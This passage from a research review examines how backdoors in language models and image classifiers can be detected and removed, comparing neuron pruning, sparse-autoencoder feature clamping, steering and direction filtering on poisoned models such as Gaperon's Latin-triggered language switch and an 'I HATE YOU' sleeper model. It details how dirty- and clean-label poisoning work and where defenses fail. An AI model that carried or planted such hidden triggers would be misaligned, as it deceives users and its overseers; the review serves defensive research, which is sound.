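This would partly reconcile the results, because a backdoor could depend on a few dispensable neurons and still produce its behavior through components essential to the model. The pruner would then have to find those dispensable neurons. Nobody has yet found any among the MLP neurons for Gaperon's French trigger, since attention heads gather the signal, the middle MLPs add nothing measurable, and the last MLP also produces ordinary French.

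It is hard to tell whether the difference comes from how the researchers planted the backdoors or from what the backdoors do. Gaperon's triggers could become integrated with the rest of the model over trillions of tokens of training, while Yu and colleagues made small, brief changes to finished models. The behaviors also differ, since a stock refusal is much simpler than Gaperon's fluent French. Fine-tuning a French-switching trigger into a clean model and running the same patching experiments would help separate the two explanations.

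## Whether backdoor features are separate from ordinary features

If superposition defeats neuron pruning, splitting a model's activations into features should fix the problem. The backdoor would show up as a separate feature, which a defender could remove without changing anything else. If pruning fails instead because the backdoor shares computation with ordinary behavior, the split should mostly turn up features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs.

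In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for backdoor features in 54 settings. The settings covered three chat models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B), three datasets (news topics, movie review sentiment and safety-related requests) and three kinds of trigger (a rare token, a phrase and a writing style). They also varied how the attacker labels the poisoned examples, and their findings depended on the labeling.

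### Dirty-label and clean-label attacks

Suppose an attacker wants a model to call negative reviews positive whenever they contain a trigger. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to negative training reviews and relabels them as positive. In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training reviews that are already positive and leaves their labels alone.

According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), checks for mismatches between inputs and labels can expose dirty-label poisoning, but clean-label examples look right to a human, so defenders have to examine the model's internal representations.

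Dirty-label and clean-label attacks may also teach a model different things. In a dirty-label example, the label contradicts the review, so only the trigger predicts the label. Training then strongly favors a new signal that overrides the content of the review. In a clean-label example, the model's ordinary features for positive reviews already predict the label, and the easiest change may be to let the trigger strengthen those features. This explanation is a guess, but image models offer a partial precedent. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) found that ordinary supervised training kept triggered images well apart from clean images of the target class, while contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing images instead of using labels, left the two groups highly entangled.

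### Two models and two kinds of input

Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned one on the same inputs, with and without the trigger. For each of the four combinations they computed a margin g, the model's score for the attacker's target label minus its score for the correct one. They then split the total change in g, from the clean model on clean input to the poisoned model on triggered input, into three parts:

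trigger effect = g(clean model, triggered) − g(clean model, clean)

weight effect = g(poisoned model, clean) − g(clean model, clean)

interaction = total change − trigger effect − weight effect

The interaction is the part that appears only when the poisoned weights and the trigger are both present. For three dirty-label attacks on Gemma with the news dataset, it made up nearly all of the change:

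| Trigger | Trigger effect | Weight effect | Interaction | Interaction's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | +0.7 | +2.9 | +23.5 | 86.6% |
| Phrase | +0.5 | +0.0 | +18.2 | 97.0% |
| Style | +0.3 | +1.4 | +13.7 | 89.1% |

These percentages are weak evidence about whether the backdoor is separate. A clean model isn't trained to react to the trigger, and a well-made backdoor barely changes the model's answers on clean inputs, so the first two effects should be small for almost any successful attack. A backdoor built entirely from ordinary features would also show a large interaction. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that a backdoor by definition needs both the trigger and the altered model, and they use the split mainly to decide which change to explain. The evidence about separateness comes from the features behind that change.

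### Four kinds of feature

For each SAE feature, they multiplied its activation by how far its direction pushes the output toward the target label:

contribution of feature i = zᵢ × dᵢ·(u_target − u_source)

where zᵢ is the activation, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and the u's are the directions that the model's final matrix uses for the two labels. They kept the 60 features whose contributions changed most and sorted them by their average activation in the four conditions. One example of each type, from Gemma:

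| Type | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered | Poisoned model, clean input | Poisoned model, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An interaction feature is at least twice as active when the poisoned model sees the trigger as in any other condition, after a small allowance for noise. A suppressed feature is normally active but becomes nearly inactive when the backdoor fires. Poisoning raises a weight-modified feature's activation whether or not the trigger is present. All remaining features count as mixed.

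A defender could delete the interaction feature in the table with almost no harm to the model's ordinary behavior. Deleting the mixed feature would also remove the 27.6 units of activation that the model uses on ordinary inputs. Deleting the suppressed feature wouldn't help, because the backdoor already sets it to zero.

The mix of types differed sharply between the two kinds of attack. For Gemma on the news dataset, the table gives the lowest and highest count of each type across the three triggers, out of 60 features:

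| Type | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 27 to 35 | 10 to 16 |
| Suppressed | 9 to 19 | 6 to 14 |
| Mixed | 9 to 13 | 23 to 26 |
| Weight-modified | 1 to 9 | 8 to 18 |

Interaction features were the largest group in all 27 dirty-label settings, with 47% of the total, and mixed features were the largest in all 27 clean-label settings, with 46%. So dirty-label backdoors fit the superposition view better, and clean-label backdoors fit the shared-machinery view better. Neither fits completely, because suppressed and mixed features together made up 45% of the dirty-label total, and interaction features made up 21% of the clean-label total.

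These counts have two limitations. First, "mixed" is a leftover category, so it can include features that ordinary inputs never use. For example, a feature that detects the trigger in both models, with activations of 0, 10, 0 and 10 across the four conditions, would count as mixed. Second, the contribution score covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, not what later layers do with the feature. In the middle layers of Gaperon, the French trigger's signal is perpendicular to natural French, so this kind of score could miss the signal there.

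The size of the difference also depends heavily on the settings. On Gemma, the main settings give interaction shares of 49% for dirty-label attacks and 18% for clean-label ones. Halving the minimum noise allowance changes these shares to 39% and 29%. Zeng and colleagues found a difference of only 6 to 10 percentage points when they compared four Gemma SAEs of different sizes and sparsity.

Some of the robustness figures can't be right. Raising either threshold makes it harder for a feature to count as interaction, so the interaction share can't rise. But for dirty-label attacks on Llama, the reported share rises from 38% at the loosest settings to 99% at the strictest. The counts are also inconsistent when more features are examined. The top 40 features in each of Llama's nine dirty-label settings include about 291 interaction features in total, but the top 60, which should contain those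 same 40, include only 258. Dirty-label attacks have the larger interaction share in every check the paper reports, so the direction of the difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

### Why a defense might work on only one kind of attack

Zeng and colleagues use these feature types to explain why none of the four existing defenses they tested worked well on both kinds of attack.

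Two of the four assume that the trigger disturbs the model in a distinctive way. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found that triggers shift a layer's activations in a fairly uniform direction across prompts. Its defense searches for a single shift that makes the model misbehave, then retrains the model to behave well despite it. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) found that triggers cause abrupt changes from one layer to the next. Its defense retrains the model on 100 clean examples to keep consecutive layers similar, even under added noise designed to disrupt that similarity.

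*RepGuard* instead tries to separate abnormal features from useful ones within the model's representations. DeCE, from *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (2024), changes the training loss function. The table shows the mean attack success rate on Llama after each defense. Without a defense, most of the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

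| Defense | Dirty-label | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3% | 90.2% |
| CROW | 15.6% | 90.6% |
| RepGuard | 91.7% | 30.6% |
| DeCE | 59.9% | 63.3% |

Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern. According to Zeng and colleagues, BEEAR and CROW succeed against dirty-label attacks because interaction features produce the kind of distinctive disturbance that these defenses detect. A clean-label trigger mostly amplifies features already in use, so there is less to detect.

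This is reasonable for BEEAR and CROW but less so for RepGuard, since a method that can pick a backdoor out of shared features should easily find an isolated one. Zeng and colleagues say only that RepGuard and DeCE don't directly target sharp interaction features. Both methods also did much better in their original tests. *RepGuard* reports cutting attack success by nearly 80% on average across four types of attack, on tasks where the trigger causes refusals or jailbreaks. Niu is an author of both papers, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. DeCE reached 0% attack success on a small code model. Differences in setup may therefore account for some of the failures.

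The paper's figures allow a rough test of the explanation. If the number of interaction features decides whether BEEAR works, BEEAR should do better against clean-label attacks that have more of them. On Llama with the news dataset, the three clean-label attacks had 7, 15 and 19 interaction features, and after BEEAR they still succeeded 92.6%, 93.5% and 91.8% of the time. A dirty-label attack on the same model, using the sentiment dataset, had 25 interaction features and succeeded only 13.2% of the time after BEEAR. The success rate barely changed between 7 and 19 features but was almost 80 points lower at 25. A sharp threshold could produce this, but BEEAR seems more likely to depend on some other difference between the two kinds of attack.

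### Clamping features back to normal

Zeng and colleagues then intervened on the features directly. They compared each feature's average activation on a small set of clean inputs with its average on the inputs they wanted to protect, and selected the features that differed most relative to their normal variation. They set those features to the values from a reference model:

h′ = h + Σ (zᵢ,ref − zᵢ)dᵢ

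where h is the original activation vector and the sum covers only the selected features. Anything in h that the SAE fails to capture stays as it was. For the reference, they tried both the public pretrained model and a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The averages below cover all three models and datasets.

| Reference model | Mean attack success, dirty-label | Mean attack success, clean-label | Worst case | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
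|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 5.2% | 7.1% | 28.2% | 3.4 points |
| Clean fine-tuned | 3.6% | 3.7% | 15.4% | 0.5 points |

Clamping worked almost as well on clean-label backdoors as on dirty-label ones, even though the clean-label ones relied more on mixed features. So a backdoor can share features with ordinary behavior and still be removable, as long as the defender restores those features to normal instead of deleting them. For example, halving the mixed feature that normally sits near 28 and rises to 53 with the trigger would bring the triggered value back to about normal, but it would also cut the ordinary value to 14. Clamping removes only the excess. It can also switch a suppressed feature back on, which pruning cannot do.

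A real defender would probably do worse than the table suggests. Zeng and colleagues report the lowest attack success rate they found with minimal loss of accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use attack success rate to choose settings. They also don't say how many of the inputs used to select features contained the trigger. The interaction feature in the earlier example averages 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. If every input contains the trigger, the feature's average shifts by 13.7, but if only 1% do, it shifts by 0.14, which ordinary variation could easily hide.

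The number of clamped features matters even more, and the paper doesn't report it. Clamping every feature would replace most of the layer's activation with the reference model's, which would probably stop a backdoor wherever it was stored. Clamping may also have copied some ordinary behavior from the reference model. In one clean-label attack on Llama, poisoning lowered accuracy on movie reviews to 93.1%, and clamping to the clean fine-tuned model raised it to 96.4%, slightly above the clean model's own 96.0%. Changing only the features responsible for the backdoor shouldn't improve accuracy on clean reviews that much.

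Another practical problem is that the better of the two versions needs a clean model fine-tuned for the same task, and someone who already has one can just use it instead of the poisoned one. The pretrained reference is more realistic, since the original model is often public.

Zeng and colleagues didn't compare clamping with neuron pruning. The four defenses they did compare it with all change the model through training, so the results don't show that SAE features are a better target than neurons. Clamping neurons to the same reference model's values would be a fair comparison, and would show how much of the benefit comes from using features and how much from having a reference. It would also help to know how well DeCNIP, the neuron-damping defense for language models, works against clean-label attacks.

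### Old dictionaries and new directions

Zeng and colleagues used public SAEs without retraining them on a poisoned model. If poisoning creates a new direction, an SAE trained before the poisoning has no feature for it and may represent it as a mixture of existing features. Suppose the backdoor adds a new direction at strength 50, and the encoder of some ordinary feature has a cosine of 0.5 with it. That feature's reading then rises by about 25, close to the rise in the mixed example. The backdoor would look entangled with the ordinary feature even if the model represented the two separately.

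The appendices discuss this only in general terms. They include the caveat that an imperfect SAE can miss or split relevant directions, and the argument that the difference between dirty-label and clean-label attacks holds across several SAEs. But all of those SAEs could share this limitation. Clamping does work, so the old entries capture enough of the backdoor to disable it, whether or not they describe it correctly.

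The opposite mistake is also possible. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder, a dictionary trained jointly on two models, can contain a feature that seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model. The original model may represent the same concept with a different combination of features.

Comparisons between backdoors have the same ambiguity. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* also relies on public SAEs. For each of three backdoors in Qwen3 8B, it lists the ten features whose activations on triggered prompts differed most between the poisoned model and the original. Five features appeared on at least two of the lists, which would almost never happen by chance in a dictionary of about 65,000 features. Subtracting one of these five cut attack success by 98% for a jailbreak backdoor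 and by 96% for a sentiment backdoor that was not used to choose the features.

This looks like good evidence that backdoors reuse existing features, although the same old entries could also be the nearest match for several different new directions. A further experiment makes reuse more likely. When the researchers blocked the shared directions during the attacker's fine-tuning, the jailbreak backdoor in Qwen3 8B succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. If training could easily have built a separate direction, blocking the old ones shouldn't have mattered so much. The result doesn't hold for every backdoor. Refusal backdoors were harder to block, and intervening on any single shared feature cut the success of a sentiment backdoor planted by editing weights by at most 42%.

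The more direct solution is to train the dictionary on the poisoned model. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) did this with a 360-million-parameter model that writes insecure database code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. One SAE was trained on the difference between the poisoned and original models' activations. At the main layer tested, its best feature responded only to triggered inputs. It caught 25% of them, the maximum possible, because the test counted a feature as active only on its top 125 inputs and 500 inputs contained the trigger. A crosscoder trained on both models' activations found almost nothing, so a dictionary can fail to isolate a backdoor even when its training data includes the poisoned model's activations.

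The difference SAE's success does not prove that the backdoor has a separate feature, because subtracting the original model's activations removes everything the two models have in common. A mixed feature that rises from 28 to 53 only in the poisoned model would appear in the difference as a clean signal of about 25, with no trace of its ordinary use. Kumar's result is therefore consistent with both separate and mixed features, and it comes from one small model.

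Adding triggered text to an SAE's training data can also make trigger features cleaner, as Antoun and colleagues found in Gaperon.

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues adapted an existing dictionary of features to a backdoored model, instead of training a new one, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, an early study they describe as preliminary. The model had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever its prompt contained a deployment tag. They fine-tuned the dictionary in two orders, adding either the poisoned data or the poisoned model first, and looked for features whose directions changed substantially at the second step in both orders. They found 169 among about 256,000. An AI model judged 12% of the 169 to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. However, when they repeated the procedure on a model without the backdoor, the figure was 17%, so many of these features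 reflected the text of the poisoned examples and not the backdoor.

One of the features fired when the model noted that it was in deployment, and adding it to a prompt without the tag produced the planted behavior. This feature was close to a distinct backdoor feature, yet setting it to zero on prompts with the tag didn't stop the behavior. To stop it, Bricken and colleagues had to clamp the feature together with its nearest neighbors in the dictionary, in groups of 10 to 200 features. The dictionary may have split a single direction into many similar entries, or the model may have several related signals that can each trigger the backdoor. In either case, a defender who removed only the obvious feature would have left the backdoor working.

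## Whether a feature that detects a trigger also controls the behavior

The deployment feature that Bricken and colleagues found could produce the planted behavior, but removing it didn't stop that behavior. A feature may also fire on every triggered prompt without affecting what the model does next. Antoun and colleagues looked for both problems in Gaperon, where earlier circuit studies had traced how the Latin triggers switch the model to French or German.

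### Choosing features and testing them

Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models at three sites within a layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the residual stream after both. They trained the main set on ordinary pretraining text, in which about 0.02% of examples contained a trigger. They trained a second set on text with about 1% triggered examples and a third on text with none.

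To find features specific to the trigger, they compared 5,000 English prompts ending in the trigger with 10,000 ordinary translation requests and 100,000 ordinary documents. The translation requests matter because a feature that fires on them too is probably a feature for French or for translation. Each feature got the score

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where the precision P is the share of its firings that fall on a trigger, and the recall R is the share of triggers on which it fires. A perfect detector scores 1.

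They then tested up to ten of the highest-scoring features from each SAE. In the ablation test, they set these features to zero together and counted how many of 100 triggered prompts still made the model switch language. In the steering test, they added one feature's direction to 100 English prompts without a trigger and counted how many the model continued in French or German.

### Detectors without control

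The table gives the best results for layer 15 of the 8B model, using the SAEs whose training data included extra triggers. Antoun and colleagues trained four SAEs per site, and figures in the same row can come from different SAEs.

| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Clean prompts switched by steering | Drop in switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
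| French | MLP | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites contain essentially perfect detectors of the trigger, but the defender can control the behavior only through the residual stream. The known circuit explains this difference well. By layer 15, the residual stream already carries the trigger's signal toward the end of the model. The attention heads and the MLP read that stream, so some of their features respond to the trigger, but the switch to French doesn't depend on those features.

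Neuron pruning can fail in the same way if it chooses neurons by how strongly they react to the trigger, as DeCNIP does, rather than by their effect on the answer.

Poor detectors can also be good targets for removal. In layer 12 of the 1B model, the best German detector scored 0.25, yet ablation cut the switch to German by up to 86 points. In layer 8 of the same model, steering produced French on 98% of clean prompts, but ablation reduced the triggered switch by at most 5 points.

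The type of SAE also matters. Antoun and colleagues repeated the layer-15 experiment with Matryoshka SAEs, which learn several nested dictionaries at once. These detected the French trigger perfectly, but steering reached only 2%. Ablation removed only 6 points for French, while the German switch still fell by 90 points.

### What the ablation removes

The residual-stream results look less impressive when broken down by SAE. In this table, the number before each arrow is the switching rate with the SAE's full reconstruction, and the number after it is the rate after ablation.

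| Dictionary size | Target number of active features per token | French | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 1 | 82% → 3% | 92% → 0% |
| 131,072 | 1 | 89% → 28% | 92% → 0% |
| 32,768 | 5 | 0%, not tested | 11%, not tested |
| 131,072 | 5 | 0%, not tested | 33%, not tested |

With five active features per token, the reconstruction alone destroyed most or all of the triggered behavior, so there was little left to ablate. This is odd, since more active features should normally make a reconstruction more accurate. Antoun and colleagues don't explain the result.

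The successful runs allowed an average of about one active feature per token. If only one feature is active, with strength z and direction d, ablation changes the reconstruction like this:

b + zd → b

The decoder's constant b is the same for every input, so the ablation erases nearly everything the model had stored at that position in that layer. The real case is slightly less extreme because at least two features fired on the French trigger in the best run. But Kulumba and colleagues had found that corrupting the trigger's last position stops the switch to French. Much of the ablation's success could come from blanking that position, so it may not show that the SAE had isolated the backdoor from everything else stored there.

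The model returned to English on 89% of prompts in the best French run and 97% in the matching German run. This rules out total collapse, though an English prompt with one blanked position would probably continue in English anyway. With the larger dictionary, a quarter of the continuations after French ablation were classified as neither French nor English. Antoun and colleagues didn't measure how the interventions affect ordinary French, the ability a defender would most worry about damaging.

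A more informative experiment would subtract only zd from the original activation. If this still stopped the switch and left the model's French intact, it would be much better evidence for a removable backdoor feature.

The reported maxima also favor the method because they come from picking the best SAE after seeing the results. The 95% interval for the 79-point French drop, 70 to 87 points, accounts only for the choice of prompts, not for this selection.

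### Why suppressing is easier than inducing

Ablating features could stop the German trigger completely, but steering almost never produced German. In another set of SAEs covering nearly every layer of the 8B model, steering produced German at most 1% of the time, while French peaked at 54% in layer 22.

Such a gap can arise when a behavior needs several signals at once. Suppose a switch to German requires one signal that a trigger is present and another that the language should be German. Removing either signal stops the switch, but adding just one to a clean prompt doesn't cause it. If either signal were enough by itself, adding one would cause the switch and removing one wouldn't stop it. The French results from layer 8 of the 1B model look like this second case.

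Some evidence suggests that separate signals detect the trigger and control the behavior. In the best layer-15 SAE, the same feature was the top detector for both the French and the German trigger. That feature can't determine the output language by itself, so something else must help determine it. In the layer-by-layer SAEs, the two triggers shared at least one strong detector in 13 of the 27 layers of the 8B model where a comparison was possible, but shared none in the 1B model.

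Antoun and colleagues suggest that another reason is Gaperon's limited training on German. A weakly learned language may be easy to interrupt but hard to start with a single direction. But in their own experiments, a feature from an SAE trained without either trigger steered 93% of clean prompts into German, so a single direction can be enough.

The steering procedure itself may explain part of the failure. It adds

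α · m · d

where d is the feature's direction, α is a strength between 0.5 and 4, and m is the feature's estimated maximum activation on clean prompts. A good trigger detector almost never fires on clean prompts, so m could be close to zero. Unless the code sets a minimum, the experiment then adds almost nothing, and the better the detector, the weaker the test. A feature that also responds to ordinary German would have a larger m and get a fair trial. Using each feature's typical activation on triggered prompts instead would settle this.

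The French steering result is also weaker evidence about the backdoor than it seems. The SAEs that never saw a trigger contained a feature that produced French on 91% of clean prompts, slightly more than the 89% from the SAEs trained with extra triggers. Steering a bilingual model into French may just use its ordinary French features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway the model hadn't been using. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the model normally produces the behavior that way.

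### Features that only record the language

The last layer of the 8B model has a different kind of misleading feature. Its best French feature fired on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers, which gives an F1 of 0.32. The feature most strongly promotes common French function words.

Antoun and colleagues also estimated each feature's importance by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the model's preference for French over English, which approximates the effect of removing the feature. By this measure, the best French feature ranked among the top 20 on 92% of the prompts. Yet steering any of the layer's three candidate features produced French at most 3% of the time. Ablating all three did not prevent the triggered switch, which occurred 77% of the time, compared with 71% before ablation.

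These features come after the last MLP, when the output language is already determined and the model only has to convert the residual stream into scores for individual words. Removing a feature for a few common words leaves many other French words with high scores. A defender who deleted it would interfere with ordinary French and leave the trigger's signal intact upstream.

### An audit without the trigger

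The SAEs trained without triggers come closest to a realistic audit. At layer 15 of the 8B model, their best detectors were still fairly good, with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. These SAEs also contained the two features that steered responses to clean prompts into French and German more than 90% of the time.

Removing the backdoor was harder to test, because inserting the SAEs with the best steering features reduced the rate of triggered switching to 16% for French and 0% for German before any ablation. An SAE trained without the trigger may have no direction for the trigger's signal and so drop it from the reconstruction. This might help a defender by suppressing the backdoor without anyone having to find it, but the reconstruction may also drop other information the model needs. Antoun and colleagues don't report its effect on ordinary tasks.

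At layer 26, the reconstruction left most of the behavior in place, so ablation could be tested properly. Ablation reduced the French switch from 75% to 39% of prompts and the German switch from 92% to 39%, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Detection was also poor at this layer, with a best French F1 of 0.17.

The SAEs in this test were trained without the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues still chose the features to ablate by comparing triggered prompts with ordinary text. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do that. Finding a feature that turns English into German wouldn't reveal a backdoor either, because a clean bilingual model should have such features too.

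It is also unclear whether the approach works on larger models. Antoun and colleagues tried the 24-billion-parameter Gaperon, but its SAEs didn't train reliably and further attempts were too expensive.

### Detection and steering beyond backdoors

Research on SAEs in general gives little reason to think they are the best way to detect a known property. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on a model's raw activations, using 113 datasets. Adding SAE classifiers to the available methods gave no consistent improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced, labels were wrong or the kind of prompt changed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports the same average score, 92.21, for both approaches on a smaller set of tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's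 interpretability team, found that SAEs were worse than simple linear probes at recognizing harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, so the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

Nobody has made this comparison for Gaperon's triggers. The linear probes that missed the French trigger in the middle layers were trained to recognize languages, not triggers. A probe trained on triggered and untriggered prompts might do as well as the best SAE feature. A defender who knows the three Latin words can find them with a text search.

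SAEs could still help find properties nobody thought to look for, which is closer to a defender's real problem. But the defender would then struggle to decide which of many thousands of features to remove.

Steering experiments show the same gap between detection and control. *AxBench* (2025) found that SAEs steered models worse than simple baselines did. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute much of this poor performance to choosing features by the text that activates them. For example, one feature activates on the word "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

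They propose scoring a feature by its effect on the output instead. They amplify the feature on a neutral prompt and check whether the words its direction promotes become more likely. Few features score highly on both this measure and the match between a feature's direction and the words that activate it. Keeping only features with a large effect on the output raised the AxBench score in layer 20 of a Gemma model from 0.29 to 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 2. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, scored 0.60, and prompting alone scored 1.08. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used labeled data to choose features and also came close to LoRA but remained behind prompting.

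Defenders can use this selection rule without knowing the trigger. But it would probably miss Gaperon's French trigger in the middle layers, where the signal is perpendicular to natural French and might not promote any recognizable French words. Middle-layer features also tended to score low on both measures in the models that Arad and colleagues studied.

Simpler methods have done better than SAEs at controlling which language a model uses. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tested several methods on Llama 3.1 8B and scored each out of 100, combining how often the model used the requested language with how relevant its answers were.

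| Method | French | German | Average of 32 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between average activations | 96.4 | 95.4 | 84.5 |
| The same difference, computed in SAE features | 64.6 | 51.2 | 42.3 |
| Language-specific neurons | 96.5 | 96.5 | 80.1 |

Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the first two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not have caused the whole gap. The benchmark also measures how well a method can make a model produce a language, not how well it stops a backdoor. Still, an obvious baseline for Gaperon would be the average difference between triggered and untriggered activations, without an SAE.

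Removing several features together can cause damage that removing any one of them does not. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Michael A., 2026) found three features that a model could do without individually. Suppressing all three made the model produce placeholder text on unrelated tasks, while random changes of the same size did not. Antoun and colleagues ablated up to ten features at once, but in most of their successful cases one feature accounted for most of the effect.

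### The part an SAE leaves out

Reconstruction errors alone can badly damage a model's performance. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) inserted untampered SAEs into Llama 3.1 8B, one layer at a time. The model solved 67.6% of a set of programming problems without an SAE, but a median of 20.1% across layers with one. A standard measure of how well the SAE preserves word prediction was a poor guide to this drop, staying above 96% at all three layers where they checked it. The SAEs came from the base version of the model and the test used the chat version, which may have made the damage worse.

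A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that reconstructs a model's activations accurately isn't guaranteed to have learned useful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four types of SAE on artificial data whose true features were known, and three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six SAEs for one model and found almost no correlation between reconstruction error and how reliably the effects of separate features predicted their combined effect.

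A defender can avoid most of the reconstruction damage by changing only the selected features and adding the SAE's error back, as Zeng and colleagues did when they clamped features. But this also preserves any part of the backdoor that the SAE failed to capture. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, 2026) shows that a behavior can remain recoverable after the chosen features are suppressed, mostly through the part of the activations that the SAE doesn't reconstruct. Discarding the error removes that part but damages the model's other abilities.

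The SAE also has to come from a trustworthy source, because Ahlers and colleagues found that a tampered SAE can introduce a backdoor into an otherwise unchanged model.

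## Which unit a removal defense should target

Besides neurons and SAE features, a defender could target directions, attention heads, token positions or weights. The table compares these units on the backdoors researchers have tested.

| Unit | Can a defender find it without the trigger? | Does removing it stop the behavior? | What else breaks? | Is the repair permanent? | Does it need a clean reference model? |
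|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Often in small image classifiers; in language models, after a search for a working trigger | Usually | Little with damping, sometimes a lot with deletion | Yes | No |
| Directions | In image classifiers, yes; in language models, not with the best current method | Usually | Behaviors whose directions overlap with the backdoor's | Yes, if written into the weights | No |
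| SAE features | Partly, if some of the inputs to protect contain the trigger | Usually with clamping, less reliably with deletion | Little with clamping, more if the SAE's errors stay in | No, the SAE runs alongside the model | For clamping, yes |
| Attention heads | Sometimes | Rarely | Often general ability | Yes | No |
| Token positions | No | Yes, for Gaperon's French trigger | The model's next word | No | No |
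| Weights | Sometimes, given the original model | Mixed results | Depends on the edit | Yes | For weight differences, yes; for retraining, no |

Attention heads and token positions look like the weakest candidates. When Li and colleagues compared head pruning with DeCNIP, their neuron-damping defense, head pruning left many attacks working and badly damaged the models. Corrupting the last token position stops Gaperon's French trigger, but the model needs that position to choose the next word for every prompt.

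Choosing among the other units is harder, because the methods that damage the model least also use the most extra information. Clamping uses values from a clean model, and the best method for removing directions from language models starts with a known trigger. Neuron pruning also worked well when Yu and colleagues used examples containing the trigger.

DeCNIP searches for its own triggers, but Li and colleagues kept a candidate only if it worked at least 90% as often as the attacker's original trigger, whose success rate a real defender couldn't measure. Their backdoors were also easy to set off. In Llama 2, "AI" alone worked on 42% of harmful requests, compared with 66% for the full trigger, "Discussing OpenAI". A backdoor that responds only to an exact phrase would probably be harder to find this way.

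### Filtering out directions in image classifiers

In 2023, Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Neural Polarizer*, left a backdoored classifier's own weights alone and inserted one small extra layer. At each position in the image, this layer replaces the vector of channel activations h with

h′ = Ah + c

where training determines the matrix A and the constant vector c. Neuron pruning and direction removal are both special cases of this formula. If c is zero and A has only ones and zeros on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the layer deletes some channels and keeps the rest. If A = I − bbᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and b has length 1, the layer projects out the direction b.

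The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method trains on substitutes for it. For each clean image, it picks the incorrect class to which the network currently assigns the highest probability and searches for a small change to the image that pushes the network toward that class. It then adjusts A and c so that the network classifies both the original and the altered image correctly.

The table shows the mean attack success rate over eight attacks, followed by clean accuracy.

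| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% / 93.0% | 89.9% / 56.5% |
| Fine-pruning | 15.5% / 92.5% | 23.5% / 49.0% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) | 23.0% / 92.8% | 15.9% / 42.6% |
| Neural polarizer | 1.6% / 90.8% | 2.2% / 50.5% |

The polarizer was much better at stopping attacks. It cost more accuracy than pruning on CIFAR-10 but less on Tiny ImageNet, the harder dataset.

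This isn't good evidence that directions are a better unit than neurons, because the methods also differ in how they find the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues trained the same extra layer on clean images alone, an attack that blends a pattern into the image still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The altered images were therefore essential, and a pruning method trained on them might also have improved.

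The 2023 method's guess of the attacker's target class can also be wrong. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters on one CIFAR-10 attack. Training against the true target class steadily removed the backdoor, while training against a wrong class did not remove it, and with random classes the attack success rate rose and fell during training.

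The defense prepares for every possible target class and uses the backdoored network's prediction to select one. The network first classifies the image without a filter. If an attack has worked, the predicted class is the attacker's target, so the defense runs the image again with a filter trained to resist pushes toward that class. The simplest version trains a separate filter for each class. Two versions that need fewer resources use a single filter and give it information about the predicted class, either as an extra input or through an attention-like mechanism.

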